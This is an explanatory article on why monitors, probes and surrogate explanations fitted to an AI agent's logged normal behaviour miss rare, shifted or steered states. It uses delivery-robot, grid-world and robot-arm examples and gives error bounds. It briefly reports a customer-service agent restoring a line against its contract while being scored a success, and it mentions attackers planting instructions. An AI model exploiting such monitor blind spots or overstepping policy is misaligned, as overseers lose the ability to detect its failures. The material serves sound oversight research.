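# Coverage gaps in oversight tools fitted to an AI agent's normal behaviour

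## What deployment traces record and what oversight tools learn from them

An oversight tool is an explanation or monitor that people use to understand or check an AI agent. Some tools imitate the agent with a simpler model that a person can read. Others score its behaviour as it happens and raise an alarm. Developers usually build these tools from records of the agent's normal behaviour and often test them on similar records. A tool can then score very well on these tests but be wrong, or give no useful output, in situations that are rare in the records. The coverage gap is the difference between a tool's accuracy in the situations its developers fitted it to and its accuracy in other situations that matter.

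### Agents, states and traces

An agent observes a situation, acts, and so affects the situation it observes next. A delivery robot is an agent, and so is a language model that can call tools such as a web browser or a customer database. The situation in which an agent acts is its state. The robot's state includes its position, its load and whatever is in front of its cameras. A language model's state is text. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) treats everything the model has produced and received so far as the state, and each message or tool call as an action. The policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. A trace, or trajectory, is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run. A rollout is a run that someone starts from a given state to see what the agent does.

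Which states turn up in the traces depends on the policy and on the world around it. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a trace τ under a policy π as a product:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $d_0$ is the probability of each starting state, $\pi$ the probability that the policy picks action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $T$ the probability that the environment then moves to the next state. Averaging over the time steps gives the state distribution $d^\pi(s)$, which is how often each state occurs. A new policy changes this distribution, and so does a change in the starting states or the environment, even if the policy stays the same. For language models, Huang describes a deployment as the model and its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions and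 the environment (users included), and says that a change to any of them may change the runs. Huang also points out that a released collection of logs does not by itself specify the distribution it came from.

States are on-policy if the agent produced them itself while acting as it normally does, and off-policy if they came from another source, such as an earlier version, a person or a text generator. For language models, this depends on who wrote the text. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026), a paper on training one model to match another, contrasts a fixed corpus, often written by the "teacher" model, with text that the "student" generates itself. A student trained only on the fixed corpus must later continue from its own outputs, which may differ from that corpus. Some text falls between the two categories. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational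 Effective Theory* (2026) fitted classifiers to synthetic reasoning about dilemmas, after giving the text generator excerpts of the model's real reasoning to imitate. The paper describes the result as off-policy in content but informed by the model's style.

People also decide when a trace stops, so two records with the same number of failures can contain very different amounts of failing behaviour. In the robot experiments in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), an operator stopped failing attempts early, so only 9 to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt, about two seconds, came after the failure began. The share was 64 to 66% in a standard set of test tasks, where failed attempts by OpenVLA, a robot-control model, ran until the step limit.

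### Fitting a tool to traces

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates all or part of the agent and that people read as an explanation. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 34 works that build surrogates of a policy, half of which use decision trees. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, follow a typical method. They ran each trained game-playing agent for 1,000 episodes, recorded every state it visited and the action it chose there, and fitted a decision tree or a regression to all the pairs. For the Atari games, they first compressed each stack of screen images to 16 numbers. Using only visited states keeps the surrogate close to what the agent really does in those states, which they count as a strength.

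Some surrogates are also fitted to data from beyond the agent's own traces. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) fit a decision tree to runs of the original policy, then let the tree act. They label each state the tree reaches with the action the original policy would have taken, add these pairs to the data and fit the tree again, giving more weight to states where a wrong action could reduce reward the most. The added data cover the states that the tree's mistakes lead to, which are not necessarily the states where the agent itself fails.

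A summary of selected runs involves no imitation at all. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, ran 50 simulated games of a Pac-Man agent and kept five clips of 40 states each for people to watch. They chose the clips by the importance of a state,

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's own estimate of the reward it will collect after taking action $a$. A high value means that, by the agent's estimate, the choice matters a great deal. The method can pick out a rare moment, as long as that moment occurred somewhere in the 50 games and the agent's estimates were good enough to rank it highly.

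A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind fits one to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers pass labelled prompts through the model and save the activations from a middle layer, one vector per token. They then fit the probe to predict each prompt's label from these activations. The simplest version takes a weighted sum of each vector's entries and averages the results over the prompt. The team sets a threshold on separate validation data to turn this score into a decision. The training prompts were a purpose-built collection of short prompts and multi-turn conversations. Very long inputs and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) appeared only in the tests. The "normal behaviour" a probe is fitted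 to may therefore be whatever collection its developers had available.

A monitor is any system that scores an agent's states, actions or outputs and raises an alarm, such as a probe with a threshold. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) defines a robot monitor as a function that takes the observations and actions so far and returns a number that increases the more they differ from those of successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets its alarm threshold from successful rollouts alone. Other monitors need examples of failure. Huang describes a "prefix monitor" for language models, which developers fit to the opening parts of logged runs, labelled for the event they want to predict. They leave out the last steps before a failure so that the monitor has to predict it in advance.

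Such a monitor can be no more accurate than its labels. In one of the telecom customer-service runs that Huang examined, the agent reads that a line's contract has ended, restores the line anyway, and receives a success score from the benchmark. A monitor fitted to those scores would count the run as good.

### Scoring a tool

The usual score for a surrogate is fidelity, the share of states in which it picks the same action as the agent:

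$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\}$$

The surrogate's policy is $\hat\pi$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two actions match and 0 otherwise. How often they match depends heavily on the set of states $S$. Two of the agents that Qian and colleagues trained, one for Ms. Pac-Man and one for RoadRunner, each repeated a single action throughout their rollouts. Any surrogate can match such an agent on those states, so Qian and colleagues rightly treat the comparison as uninformative.

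*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines its measure over a stated distribution of inputs, which need not be the one used for fitting. For surrogates that output probabilities, the measure averages the squared difference between surrogate and target over that distribution. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, explains that for agents one could use the states the agent visits, the states the surrogate would visit if it acted in the agent's place, or a set that somebody picks because it is interesting. The scores will generally differ, because one different action leads to a different next state, and the two policies go on to visit increasingly different states. Bewley mentions large decision trees for driving that agreed with the original policy on more than 99.9% of unseen test data, yet were only about half as good at avoiding crashes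 as medium-sized trees.

For this reason, *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) reports a separate check, in addition to test accuracy, for surrogates fitted to groups of interacting language-model agents. The check tests whether the inputs that a running group generates for itself fall inside the region covered by the surrogates' training data.

A monitor's miss rate is the share of failures it does not flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it does flag. Moving the threshold for flagging usually lowers one and raises the other. AUROC, which does not depend on a chosen threshold, is the chance that the monitor scores a random failure above a random harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a physical robot, the monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* had an AUROC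 of 0.84 (95% interval 0.64 to 1.00) and raised an alarm in 13% of successful episodes. The researchers had at most 11 failures of one task and 14 of the other to learn from.

All of these numbers are averages over whatever cases the evaluator collected, so a monitor can score well and still fail on every case of a rare kind. Suppose a delivery robot has 10,000 recorded runs, 9,990 by route A and 10 by route B. A monitor that gives the right verdict on every A run and the wrong verdict on every B run has an overall accuracy of 99.9%.

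The 99.9% accuracy figure doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed failures. If all ten B runs were harmless, the monitor raised ten false alarms, which is a nuisance. If they were the only failures in the record, the monitor missed every failure, and one that never raised an alarm would have scored the same 99.9%. The figure also holds only while one run in a thousand takes route B. Scoring the two routes separately would expose the problem, but somebody must first have thought of the routes, and in a log of a million conversations nobody may know what "route B" is.

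### Four kinds of poorly covered state

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides an agent's possible states into three sets. On-policy states are those the agent reaches with more than some small probability. Off-policy states are the others that some policy could reach, and unreachable states are the rest. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) defines reachability slightly differently, counting a state as reachable if any policy has a non-zero chance of encountering it. In Witty and colleagues' example, an agent on a grid starts from a fixed square and must move right at every step. The agent could reach the goal from the upper left corner, but no sequence of moves leads to that corner.

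For oversight it also matters what brings the agent to a state, and this splits the off-policy set further.

| Kind of state | Delivery robot | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Rare: the present policy reaches it, but seldom | Route B on an ordinary day | A customer with two half-merged accounts |
| Shifted: the agent reaches it after the policy or environment changes | A detour after a bridge closes | Conversations after an update adds a new tool |
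| Steered: somebody leads the agent there | An alley, after someone blocks the pavement | A web page with planted instructions |
| Unreachable: no permitted actions lead there | The top of a staircase, for a robot that cannot climb | A tool result that the tool cannot return |

The first three matter for safety because the agent may one day have to act in them. It never acts in an unreachable state, so a tool's error there cannot cause a real failure to be missed. Testing unreachable states can still show how well a network generalises. Witty and colleagues tested an agent trained on the arcade game Amidar, in which the player earns reward by covering line segments. They filled in one segment before play began, which put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level but in a position that training could never have produced. Its reward fell by an order of magnitude. This is good evidence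 that the network had generalised little, but the failure would not happen in the unmodified game.

However, a state is unreachable only relative to a particular environment. Witty and colleagues open with a self-driving car that meets a newly paved road after training on typical surfaces. A simulator may be unable to produce such a road, even though the car can meet one in the real world. Once the real environment can produce a state, that state belongs with the shifted ones, and a developer who set it aside as impossible has made a mistake.

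More logging helps mainly with rare states. If a state occurs in a share $p$ of independent runs, then $n$ runs contain it $np$ times on average, and the chance that none of them contains it is $(1-p)^n$. Ten times as many runs of the delivery robot would contain about 100 trips by route B, which may be enough to fit a monitor and check it. Logging can also capture a situation that occurs once in 100,000 runs, but this takes many more runs. There is a 90% chance that 10,000 runs do not contain it at all, and it takes about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

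For a shifted state, $p$ may be zero until the change happens, in which case no amount of present traffic will contain it. Retraining the agent is one such change. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, argue that for an agent that trains only on its own latest runs, only a narrow band of states along its current trajectories counts as familiar, and that this band is specific to the trained policy. States that the agent met early in training stop being familiar once the policy moves elsewhere. An old log may therefore be a poor guide to a new version even when the task is the same. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* lists, among its untested cases, a probe trained on one version of a model and applied after further training. Logs from after the change help, but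 to collect them the developer has to run the agent in the new states with a monitor not yet fitted to those states.

Steered states are worse in this respect, because their frequency in ordinary traffic doesn't predict how often they will occur. An attacker can cause a situation on every run that would arise by accident once in a billion. Logs of past attacks help against the same attacks, and perhaps similar ones, but an attacker who finds that one approach is detected can try another.

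## How large the gap can be in theory

The monitor in the two-route example is 99.9% accurate as long as one run in a thousand takes route B. If that share changes, simple algebra gives the monitor's lowest possible accuracy. The same algebra applies to surrogates and probes.

### When the mix of states changes

Let $d(s)$ be the share of state $s$ in the traffic on which developers fitted and tested a tool, and $d'(s)$ its share in the traffic where people later use the tool. Let $\ell(s)$ be the chance that the tool is wrong in state $s$. Its error on the old traffic is the average $e = \sum_s d(s)\,\ell(s)$. On the new traffic, its error is

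$$e' = \sum_s d'(s)\,\ell(s) = \sum_s d(s)\,\frac{d'(s)}{d(s)}\,\ell(s) \;\le\; C e, \qquad C = \max_s \frac{d'(s)}{d(s)}$$

The second step multiplies and divides each term by $d(s)$. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses a general form of this equality, which is also the basis of importance sampling, a way of estimating how often rare events happen. The last step replaces every ratio with the largest one, $C$. For example, if no state becomes more than twice as common, the error can at most double.

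Now suppose that 30% of the delivery robot's runs take route B. The share of B has risen from 0.001 to 0.3, a ratio of 300, while the share of A has fallen. So $C$ is 300, $e$ is 0.001, and the bound on the new error is 0.3. The monitor is still wrong only on the B runs, so its accuracy falls from 99.9% to 70%, the lowest the bound allows.

Another bound adds a term instead of multiplying. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of states:

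$$TV(d,d') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s |d'(s)-d(s)|, \qquad e' \le e + TV(d,d')$$

The bound holds because the error grows fastest if the tool is wrong in every state that became more common and right in every state that became rarer. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) describes it as the simplest bound for this problem and takes it from work by Ben-David and colleagues. In the two-route example the distance is 0.299, so the limit is again 30%. For other changes the two bounds can differ widely, as these cases show for a tool with an old error of 0.1%:

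| Change in the traffic | Limit from the ratio bound | Limit from total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Route B rises from 0.1% to 30% of runs | 30% | 30% |
| Half the traffic becomes 1.5 times as common, and the other half becomes half as common | 0.15% | 25.1% |
| 5% of runs take a detour that never occurred before | none | 5.1% |

In the last row, $d(s)$ is zero for the detour, so the ratio is infinite and the ratio bound gives no limit. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) deals with this by applying a ratio bound to new traffic where the old data have some coverage and assuming the worst everywhere else. In simplified form, the new error is at most $Ce + m$, where $C$ now covers only the states with $d(s) > 0$ and $m$ is the share of new traffic in states with $d(s) = 0$. The paper assumes that $m$ is small, which may be reasonable for a bridge closure that affects one run in twenty.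 It's a poor assumption for steered states, because an attacker can use an unrecorded trick every time. Then $m$ is 1 for the attacks, and a tool with a perfect test score could miss all of them.

For language models, even a modest update can make $C$ very large. By the product formula for traces, the probability of a conversation includes a factor for each action the model has taken. If an update makes each of 50 successive actions 10% more likely, the state after them becomes $1.1^{50}$, or about 117, times as common. Nobody can measure this ratio for a single long conversation, because almost every long conversation occurs only once. Developers can group conversations, say by topic or tool, and compare each group's share before and after the update. But a group's ratio is an average over its members, so the largest group ratio can be far below $C$.

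Both bounds also assume that the right answer in each state stays the same. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021) gives the full theorem, which has a third term for how often the right answer differs between the old and new settings. For a surrogate, the right answer is whatever the agent does. If retraining changes the agent's action in 5% of states, a surrogate that copied the old agent perfectly is now wrong in those states, even if the traffic hasn't changed. For a monitor, the right answer can change when a new refund policy turns a harmless action into a violation.

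### What a clean record proves

A record with no failures doesn't make the bound zero, because $e$ is the true error rate and a finite record can only limit it. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs contain no failure, $(1-p)^n$, falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after $n$ clean runs, $3/n$ is a 95% upper limit on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses the rule to plan its size. It needs a few hundred runs in each condition to support a claim that an agent causes damage in fewer than 1% of runs.

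The upper limit an evaluator reports can be far above the true failure rate. A failure that happens once in 10 million runs has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in one million samples. An evaluator who sees none can correctly report an upper limit of 3 in a million, 30 times the true rate. If the deployed agent then makes a billion runs, about 100 of them will fail.

Very rare failures can require an impractical amount of testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a self-driving car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million fault-free miles. They point out that the company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying. By the rule of three, 95% confidence takes about 300 million miles without an accident.

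A test with no recorded failures is much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the odds for AdvBench, a set of 520 adversarial prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1% of such prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of getting through the set without giving one, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. A model that gives a harmful answer to one in 10,000 would pass about 95% of the time.

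The sample size in these calculations is the number of independent trials, which is often smaller than the number of entries in a log. Prompts written from one template tend to succeed or fail together, as do the steps of one conversation. Kaur shows that a set of prompts in groups of 25, with a correlation of just 0.1 within each group, carries about as much information as an independent set 29% of its size. If the steps in a conversation nearly always fail together, a million logged steps from 10,000 conversations could carry little more information than 10,000 independent samples.

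A clean record also applies only to the traffic it came from. Suppose the robot's monitor had made no mistakes in all 10,000 recorded runs. The 95% limit on its error would be 0.03%, but once 30% of runs took route B, the ratio bound would raise this limit to 9%. The ten recorded B runs give a similar limit on their own, and the other 9,990 runs add almost no information about that route. Ten correct verdicts are compatible with an error rate of up to 26% on route B, and 30% of 26% is about 8%.

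If the record contained no B runs, it would give no limit for them. Kaur similarly argues that a clean benchmark test places no limit on the harm rate in deployment without some assumption linking the test prompts to deployment. To see how far the two can differ, Kaur compared the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use, and real attacks may be much closer to the benchmarks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check.

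The number of attempts matters too. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task. Evaluators often divide such a task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. The researchers calculate how many attempts the agent could then make in deployment before they could no longer be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after each failure.

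Even these figures depend on an assumption that the test does not check. The agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment must never be higher than its chance from the prepared state, whatever has happened earlier in the attempt. It isn't enough for this to hold on average. Suppose a hidden condition, present in 1% of deployments, makes every attempt succeed, and every attempt fails without it. Testing two milestones separately would give a 1% success rate for each. Multiplying these gives a 0.01% chance of passing both at the first try, but the real chance is 1%.

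### Errors that compound when a surrogate acts

So far the new traffic has come from outside the tool, but a surrogate that acts in the agent's place produces its own. This makes it a case of imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert (here, the agent) from examples.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert in a share $\epsilon$ of the states that the expert visits, and that each step of a run costs between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the learner's total cost $J(\hat\pi)$ is then at most

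$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's cost. One factor of $T$ comes from the $T$ chances to make a first mistake. The other comes from what may follow. Levine and colleagues explain that a mistake can take the learner into states unlike its training data, where the figure $\epsilon$ no longer holds, and it may go on making mistakes until the run ends. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a robot that grasps an object slightly out of line and then faces a situation that the demonstrations did not cover.

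Over 100 steps with a disagreement rate of 0.1%, $T^2\epsilon$ is 10. The learner takes about five wrong actions per run on average if its first mistake makes every later action wrong, and 0.1 if mistakes don't affect later actions. Ross and colleagues cite problems in which the cost does grow with the square of the run's length, so no bound that holds for every case can grow more slowly.

The growth can be linear if the learner's error is $\epsilon$ on the states it visits itself:

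$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small if the expert can recover within a few steps, but if a wrong turn sends a robot down a staircase, $u$ may be close to $T$, and the bound becomes quadratic again. To get a low error on the learner's own states, developers need to know what the expert would do there. The DAgger algorithm and the tree-fitting method of Bastani and colleagues both collect this information in rounds.

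Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that quadratic growth is avoidable in some settings, even when the learner has only the expert's runs. For learners that maximise the probability of the expert's recorded actions, they proved that the number of expert runs needed does not have to grow with the length of a run, as long as the total reward stays within a fixed range and the learner's class of models is suitably limited but includes the expert. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not increase the share of reward lost.

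That last condition is a problem for surrogates, because developers deliberately make them simpler than the agent. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the learner can't represent the expert exactly, standard training may pick a poor model even though a good one is among the available models. The ratio of the poor model's error to the good one's can then grow in proportion to the run's length. A small decision tree that stands in for a large network can't represent the network exactly, so the optimistic result is probably a poor guide to how the tree will behave over a long run.

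The problem can be worse still when actions are continuous, as motor commands are. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a smooth, deterministic learner's error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a system where small disturbances die out on their own. Simple imitation avoids this if the data are spread widely enough over the states around the expert's usual path. Records of a robot that does a task almost the same way each time are unlikely to have that spread.

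Noise in the records can also be a reason to train a learner on states it visits itself. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that sees only a noisy version of the expert it should match. If it learns from records alone, the number of runs it needs can grow exponentially with the length of a run, but the growth is only polynomial if it can query the noisy expert in states it visits itself. This could matter when developers want a surrogate to show a language model's most likely behaviour but have fitted it to randomly sampled outputs.

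Most of these results concern reward, but a surrogate can earn the same reward as the agent while behaving differently. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes work in which student models were about as accurate as their teachers but assigned very different probabilities to the next word or word fragment. A surrogate like that would work well in place of the agent, but using it to explain the agent would be misleading.

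Errors don't compound for a monitor that only watches. Its verdicts don't affect what the agent does, so a mistake at one step can't lead to unfamiliar states at the next. If it is wrong on 0.1% of steps, it makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in a run of 100 steps. The ratio and total-variation bounds still apply if the agent's traffic changes. All of this also holds for a surrogate that people consult one step at a time, in states the agent has reached on its own. A monitor whose alarm pauses the agent or hands control to a person is different, because the interruption changes which states come next.

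### Why the gap has to be measured

The bounds give the worst case, which rarely occurs. A second monitor for the delivery robot could be right on every B run and wrong on 10 of the 9,990 A runs, so its recorded accuracy would also be 99.9%. When 30% of runs take route B, $C$ is 300 for both monitors, but the first one's accuracy falls to 70% while the second one's rises slightly, to 99.93%. The recorded accuracy and the change in traffic are the same for both, so any formula that uses only those two facts gives the same result for both.

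*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* calls the total-variation bound over-pessimistic because it allows a tool's errors to fall in any set of states, while a real tool, such as a tree with only a few branches, can go wrong only in certain patterns. Tighter bounds take these patterns into account. However, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), these bounds usually include a term that reflects how hard it is for any one model to do well in both settings, and nobody can estimate that term from the available data. If no small tree can imitate the robot on both routes, the term is large, and developers won't find this out from A runs alone.

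Bounding a monitor's error in particular states requires labelled cases from those states. If the monitor correctly classifies 300 independent trips by route B, the rule of three puts its error rate on that route below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That limit holds whether route B makes up 0.1% of the traffic or 30%, as long as the trips stay similar.

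## Why the failures that remain lie where the data are thin

The worst-case bounds allow a tool's errors to occur anywhere, but training doesn't leave an agent's failures in random places. Developers notice the frequent failures and train them away, so those that remain tend to be rare. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, use "curse of rarity" to mean the scarcity of safety-critical events among the many situations a car can meet. Training can also teach an agent rules that work only on its usual path, and it can more quickly remove the failures a monitor detects than those it misses.

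### Cues that hold only on the usual path

Two facts may be correlated in an agent's experience just because the agent always acts the same way. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. An agent that relies on such a correlation acts correctly until something moves it off its usual path.

Their main example is a small grid called the Frozen T-Maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two goals is correct. It earns 1 for reaching the right goal, loses 1 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 per step. It sees its location at every step but the signal only at the start. A trained agent can still reach the right goal without remembering the colour, because it goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then follows a separate path to each goal. After the first step, its location reveals the colour.

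To define the effect, let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state that the agent's network uses. The policy $\pi$ confounds $\Phi$ if, for some state and action,

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or if the same mismatch exists for the next state. The left side is the reward in states that the policy visits. The "do" on the right means that somebody sets $\Phi(s)$ by hand and considers every state that shares it, visited or not. In the agent's own runs, arriving at the green goal always brings a reward of 1, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. If somebody placed the agent there regardless of the signal, the reward could be 1 or −1.

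Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from the latest policy's runs, and tested them in a maze with a patch of ice that makes an agent slide from the upper path to the lower one or the reverse. An agent could also switch paths in the original maze, but a trained agent has no reason to. Scores on the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the agents settled on their two paths, while scores in the original maze stayed high.

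The researchers checked the cause by swapping the colour in the agent's memory and measuring how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the swap had a strong effect at the top right of the maze, where the agent must choose a goal. By 100,000 steps that effect was gone, and the colour mattered only at the start. Training had first produced a rule that would have worked on the ice, and then removed it.

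A developer can't detect this change from ordinary traces, because on the usual paths an agent that remembers the signal takes the same actions as one that uses only its location. A decision tree that used only location after the first step would have perfect fidelity to both agents on those paths. On the ice, it would still predict the location-only agent correctly but would be wrong about the one that remembers the signal.

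The states that could separate the two rules also become rarer as the agent improves. In a second environment, Key2Door, the agent must collect a key near one end of a corridor before it opens a door at the other end. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, estimated how often an agent would reach the last cell without the key:

| Chance of taking the best action at each step | Visits to the last cell without the key |
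|---|---|
| 50% | 16.8% |
| 60% | 6.9% |
| 70% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 0.3% |
| 90% | about 0% |

An agent can learn that the key matters only from visits to the last cell without it. If it almost never makes such visits, it can learn to go right in that cell whether or not it has the key. It then fails if a run starts beside the door without the key.

Something similar happens to larger simulated robots. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, had trained agents take over partway through other agents' successful runs. For a humanoid robot, agents trained with PPO failed in 3.9% of cases when they continued their own runs and in 81.6% when they took over from other PPO agents. Each agent balanced by holding its upper body in a particular posture, and the states of different agents barely overlapped. The failure rate was only 3.5% for a four-legged robot, which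 is hard to knock over.

Suau and colleagues count the humanoid result as a simple form of policy confounding. A simpler explanation may be that the agents never learned to recover from unfamiliar postures. Either explanation has much the same consequence for oversight, because the agents' own traces contain few examples of the states where they fall.

An agent's internal model of its environment can have the same weakness. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) finds that MuZero, which plans with a model learned from experience, has a model that evaluates unseen policies poorly. MuZero's search partly avoids the problem by favouring actions for which the model is more accurate. A developer who used the model to predict the outcome of an unusual path would lose this protection.

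### Which training changes helped

Suau and colleagues found that more varied training data helped. DQN, an algorithm that also learns from stored runs of earlier policies, performed well in the original environments and when the agent had to leave its path, but this depended on how much experience it stored. In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN kept its performance on the ice when it stored 100,000 steps, but lost it when it stored only the latest 10,000, which came from nearly identical policies. Continuing to take a random action 10% of the time fixed the problem even with the smaller store.

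For PPO, the researchers replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones. This prevented the decline in the Frozen T-Maze but did not solve the problem in Key2Door. Random actions help only if they lead the agent to the states that matter, and the table above suggests that they rarely did so in Key2Door. With two possible actions, a random choice is right half the time, so an agent that otherwise acts perfectly still takes the best action 90% of the time. At that rate it almost never reaches the last cell without the key.

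A change to the learning signal can help too. Some algorithms strengthen an action in proportion to $Q$, the reward the agent can expect after taking it. Others use the advantage, which subtracts the average value of all the states that look the same to the agent:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(\Phi(s))$$

Suppose the agent in Key2Door uses only its location and takes the best action 90% of the time. Going right from the last cell has a $Q$ of 1 with the key and 0 without it, but the advantages are 0.006 and −0.994. Visits with the key are common but barely strengthen the rule "go right here", while a rare visit without the key weakens it much more. In three small grid environments, Suau found that agents trained on advantages, unlike those trained on $Q$, coped with leaving their usual path. Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch, which removes this benefit and may explain why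 PPO did badly in the earlier experiments.

Another method is to start training runs from more varied states. Lan and colleagues restarted agents from points in their own old runs, which cut failures after a handover by more than a factor of three in most settings. Storing old data is evidently not always enough, because SAC, the algorithm in that experiment, already learned from stored experience and still failed in 38% of humanoid handovers between SAC agents without the restarts. The Explore-Go method in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* instead begins each training run with a period of exploration and uses the state the agent reaches as its starting state.

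### A better robot and an unchanged judge

Even if the agent learns no misleading cues, training can make its remaining failures harder to detect. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, call this coverage shift. They simulated a robot arm that had to put a cube in a shallow tray. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, was shown one final picture of each attempt and asked whether the robot had succeeded. The model, its instructions, the camera and the threshold for accepting an attempt stayed the same.

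The robot followed a script that drew its settings from a probability distribution. The settings included where to move the cube, how high to hold it and whether to let go. After each round of 100 attempts, the researchers fitted a new distribution to the settings from the attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. This training did not use the judge's verdicts, so it did not reward the robot for fooling the judge.

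One kind of failure was a hover, in which the gripper was still holding the cube more than 6 mm above the tray floor at the end. A hover counts as missed if the judge accepts it as a success. For any kind of failure,

$$\text{missed failures per run} = \text{failure rate} \times \text{miss rate}$$

The experiment compared a trained robot with an untrained one and with a control that the researchers refitted to all its attempts, successful or not. Each figure is an average over 20 repetitions, with 500 attempts per robot in each:

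| | Untrained | Refitted to all attempts | Trained on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Attempts ending in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Miss rate on hovers | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Missed hovers per attempt | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Share of hovers below the tray rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |

Training cut how often the robot left a cube hovering to about a ninth of the untrained rate. When the trained robot did leave a cube hovering, the judge missed it half the time, compared with 31.1% for the untrained robot, a difference of 18.9 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 28.1). Missed hovers still fell from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9%, because the drop in hovers far outweighed the higher miss rate.

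The shape of the tray explains most of this. Its rim is 20 mm above its floor, and the camera is low down in front. When the bottom of the cube is below the rim, the front wall can hide the gap beneath it, so the cube looks as though it has landed. The judge missed 86% of the untrained robot's hovers below the rim but only 6% of those at or above it. For the trained robot, the figures were 90% and 5%.

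Training reduced hovers at or above the rim by 92%, from 1,093 to 84 in 10,000 attempts, and hovers below it by 82%, from 499 to 91. If the judge's miss rate for each kind of hover had stayed at the untrained robot's level, this change in the mix would have raised the overall miss rate from 31% to 48%. The observed rate, with all repetitions pooled, was 49%.

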